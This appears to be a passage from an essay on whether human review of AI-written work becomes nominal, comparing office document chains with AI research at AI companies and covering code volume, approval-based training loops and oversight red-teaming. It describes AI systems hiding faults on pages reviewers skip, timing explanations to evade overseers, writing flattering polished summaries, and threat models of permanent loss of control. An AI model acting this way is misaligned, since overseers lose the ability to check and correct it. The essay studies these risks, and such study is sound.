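Delegation need not be permanent, even if nobody resists it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It argues that each step from delegation to permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. The office research covers delegation and some loss of understanding, but nothing in it suggests that office workers could not go back to reading the documents themselves.

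### What staff at AI companies say

AI companies are closer than ordinary offices to the situation the theory describes, because their staff use AI to build its successors. Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work and at least collaborates on more than 90 percent. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues note that this definition does not require the person to understand the work. The reviews behind the 26 percent could therefore all be effective, all be nominal or be a mixture.

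Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes several unnamed employees on what their work is like. One had not written any code for about five months. Another feels on good days that "nothing I do matters" and on bad days that "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who has said he barely looks at raw code, wrote that researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to treat work driven by the models as truly their own. He added that they increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". A pseudonymous colleague, roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another produced. The department head in the supplier case did much the same by having AI shorten an AI-written report.

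Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has published a list of steps in AI adoption. Bodkin and colleagues quote his view that Anthropic is "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, people manage by exception, stepping in only when something seems to need attention. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

These remarks come from a few people, not a survey. Selsam was writing a personal statement about AI risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing how much Claude can do. An engineer who never looks at the code may still understand an experiment well from its design and results. Even so, the statements show that some of the people closest to the technology have noticed the problem in their own work.

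### Too much to read before it is too hard to read

Researchers who study *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI with limited human effort, have long worried that AI would produce work too advanced for people to judge. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of work could overwhelm reviewers well before then.

Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend eight hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would need 64 hours to read eight times as much with the same care, even if every line were easy to understand. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a reasonable measure of how much there is to read.

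Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it already has. If writing takes 32 hours of a 40-hour job and reviewing takes eight, making the writing instantaneous makes the job only five times faster. Any further gain has to come from reviewing faster or reviewing less, which puts pressure on the reviewers.

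An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. The company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can catch errors that people miss. But Anthropic describes the bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so the estimate does not show how well Claude catches errors in code that Claude wrote.

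Anthropic also reports that over the past year its staff have corrected Claude, redirected it or taken over from it less and less often. The company treats this as a sign that the code works, and it may well be, but corrections would also become rarer if people were checking less. The same doubt applies to Claude's 76 percent success rate on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged those sessions, and a session counted as a success only if the user did not have to correct anything. Planted errors could help settle which explanation is right.

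Too much work to review is an easier problem to solve than work that is too difficult to understand. A company can produce less, or examine a random sample of the work in depth, as in a comprehension audit. Neither would help if nobody could understand the work even with unlimited time. If Bodkin and colleagues are right that volume becomes a problem before difficulty does, close reading would still work for a period if companies made time for it.

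AI companies also have ordinary document chains. When they decide whether to release a model, they may rely on a safety case or a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Barrett and colleagues blame both AI drafting and time pressure for weakening the link between these documents and real understanding. They do not report a release that went wrong for this reason. But an executive who approved a model based on an AI summary of an AI-drafted safety case would be in the same position as the director in the supplier case, and the office findings would apply directly.

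### When careless approvals become training data

Nominal review could also make future AI systems harder to review. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop:

1. A tired reviewer approves an AI agent's plan because the explanation is fluent.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the system.
3. The system produces more of what people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
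4. Reviewers see fewer reasons to stop and think, so they read even less closely.

This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval, which is easy to record, differs from the careful scrutiny the developer wanted. It is an example of Christiano's worry about easily measured goals.

The result could depend on the reviewers. Suppose an AI system summarizes reports with weak evidence. It can write a candid summary that admits the weakness or a polished one that leaves it out.

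| | Approve the candid summary | Approve the polished summary |
|---|---|---|
| People who read closely | 80% | 60% |
| People who skim | 75% | 95% |

Close readers check the source and are annoyed to find a weakness that the summary left out, while skimmers approve anything that doesn't make them hesitate. If 60 percent of reviewers read closely, reviewers approve the candid summary 78 percent of the time and the polished one 74 percent. If only 40 percent read closely, they approve the polished summary 81 percent of the time and the candid one 77 percent. Training on approvals would therefore encourage candid summaries in the first case and polished ones in the second. If polished summaries then led more people to skim, their advantage would grow.

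Nobody has measured the whole loop, but there is some evidence for parts of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. In a study of real conversations with Claude, users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs, values or actions less in touch with reality.

The strength of the loop depends on how much developers rely on human approval. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards training on feedback from other AI systems, which would limit the harm from careless approvals but also the influence of careful ones. They want developers who do use approvals to check them against independent measures of how well people are reviewing. They also suggest looking for changes in an agent's style, such as more confident or more skimmable text, as its user shows signs of fatigue.

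If developers train AI on approvals from ordinary workplaces, careless approvals would help shape the next generation of AI, so the office case would be directly relevant to overseeing more capable systems as well as an analogy for it.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Office documents | AI research at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Reading takes time and earns little credit | Similar, with added pressure to keep up with rival companies |
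| Volume | AI drafts a long report in minutes | Eight times as much code per engineer at Anthropic as in 2024 |
| Recorded approval | Signatures, minutes and clicks | Approved code changes and release decisions |
| Stakes | Usually money, sometimes a job, a home or a life | Flaws that could reach every user of a model, and possibly loss of control over AI |
| Reversibility | The organisation can usually correct the document or change the decision | A flaw may require retraining a model, and wide delegation may be hard to undo |
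| Outside checks | Outsiders can examine published documents | Most work is internal, though some independent evaluators are gaining access |
| Aims of the AI author | Not needed to explain the known errors | Could lead a system to hide faults from reviewers |

Higher stakes encourage close reading only if the reviewer shares them. Suppose one code change in 100,000 contained a catastrophic error. With the reading cost and detection rate from the earlier example, a purely selfish reviewer would read closely only if they personally stood to lose at least £8 million. An engineer can lose a job, but most of the harm would fall on other people. Conscience and rules that do not depend on each reviewer's incentives may matter more in such work.

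A clearer difference is that the office arrangement can be reversed. The director can ask for the source tomorrow and choose another supplier. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. In that scenario, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. A flaw in AI research could also become hard to undo much sooner. Bodkin and colleagues point out that once such a flaw has affected a trained model, it may be expensive to fix and difficult to detect.

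An AI company is harder to check from outside than an office in some ways and easier in others. Nobody outside the company can read most of its internal work, and rules that apply when it releases a model do not cover what happens before then. But OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which few offices would consider. Neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work. Code is also easier to test automatically than a report on pump seals.

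The AI author's aims could make the biggest difference. Suppose a reviewer closely reads ten pages of a 20-page report. An accidental error has a 50 percent chance of being on one of those pages. But if the AI system can predict which pages the reviewer will skip, it can put a fault there, and the reviewer will have no chance of seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent could choose explanations or timing to avoid an overseer's attention. Christiano adds that giving more influence to systems that seem trustworthy could simply reward them for seeming trustworthy.

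A good detection rate for randomly planted errors would therefore overstate how well reviewers could catch a system trying to deceive them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a harder test called *oversight red-teaming*, in which researchers tell an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the company's oversight catches it. They note that the proposal focuses on automated oversight, but an organisation could test human reviewers the same way.

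### Which office findings could carry over

The findings most likely to carry over are those that depend on how review is organised rather than on the type of document. An approval would still be poor evidence that the reviewer had read the material, and a more capable summariser could still leave out what a reviewer needs. Reviewers would also have less reason to read as the AI improved.

The finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is even more relevant, because it comes from experiments on AI models themselves. It is a reason to doubt the practice roon describes of having a second copy of a model read the first one's work.

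The detection rates from office work should not be applied to oversight of more capable AI. Managers found 41 percent of the errors in short documents, but that tells us little about how many errors engineers would find when checking an experiment, since they may have better tools and deeper knowledge but far more to read. The mild consequences of the known office cases are no guide either, because a refund can compensate a client for a bad report, while failed oversight of more capable AI could lead to a permanent loss of control.

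### What would count against the analogy

Comprehension audits at AI companies would be one test of the analogy. If staff kept passing demanding audits as the share of work led by Claude rose from 26 to 50 to 80 percent, delegation would not be eroding their understanding in the way the office case suggests. The analogy would also be weaker if engineers kept finding as many planted errors as before while the volume of code rose. A lack of accidents would be much weaker evidence, because work that nobody has read can still be sound.

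Another test is whether companies take work back from AI. If they regularly slowed down or withdrew tasks after discovering that nobody understood the results, this would be the resistance Jedlička expects. It would count against the theory of gradual disempowerment more than against the office findings, because it would mean that nominal review can be common for a while without becoming permanent.

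More worryingly, the analogy could also fail because of deception. Suppose a serious failure happened at an AI company because the AI system had deceived well-informed reviewers who read everything closely. Closer reading would not have prevented that failure, so the supplier report would be the wrong model for it.
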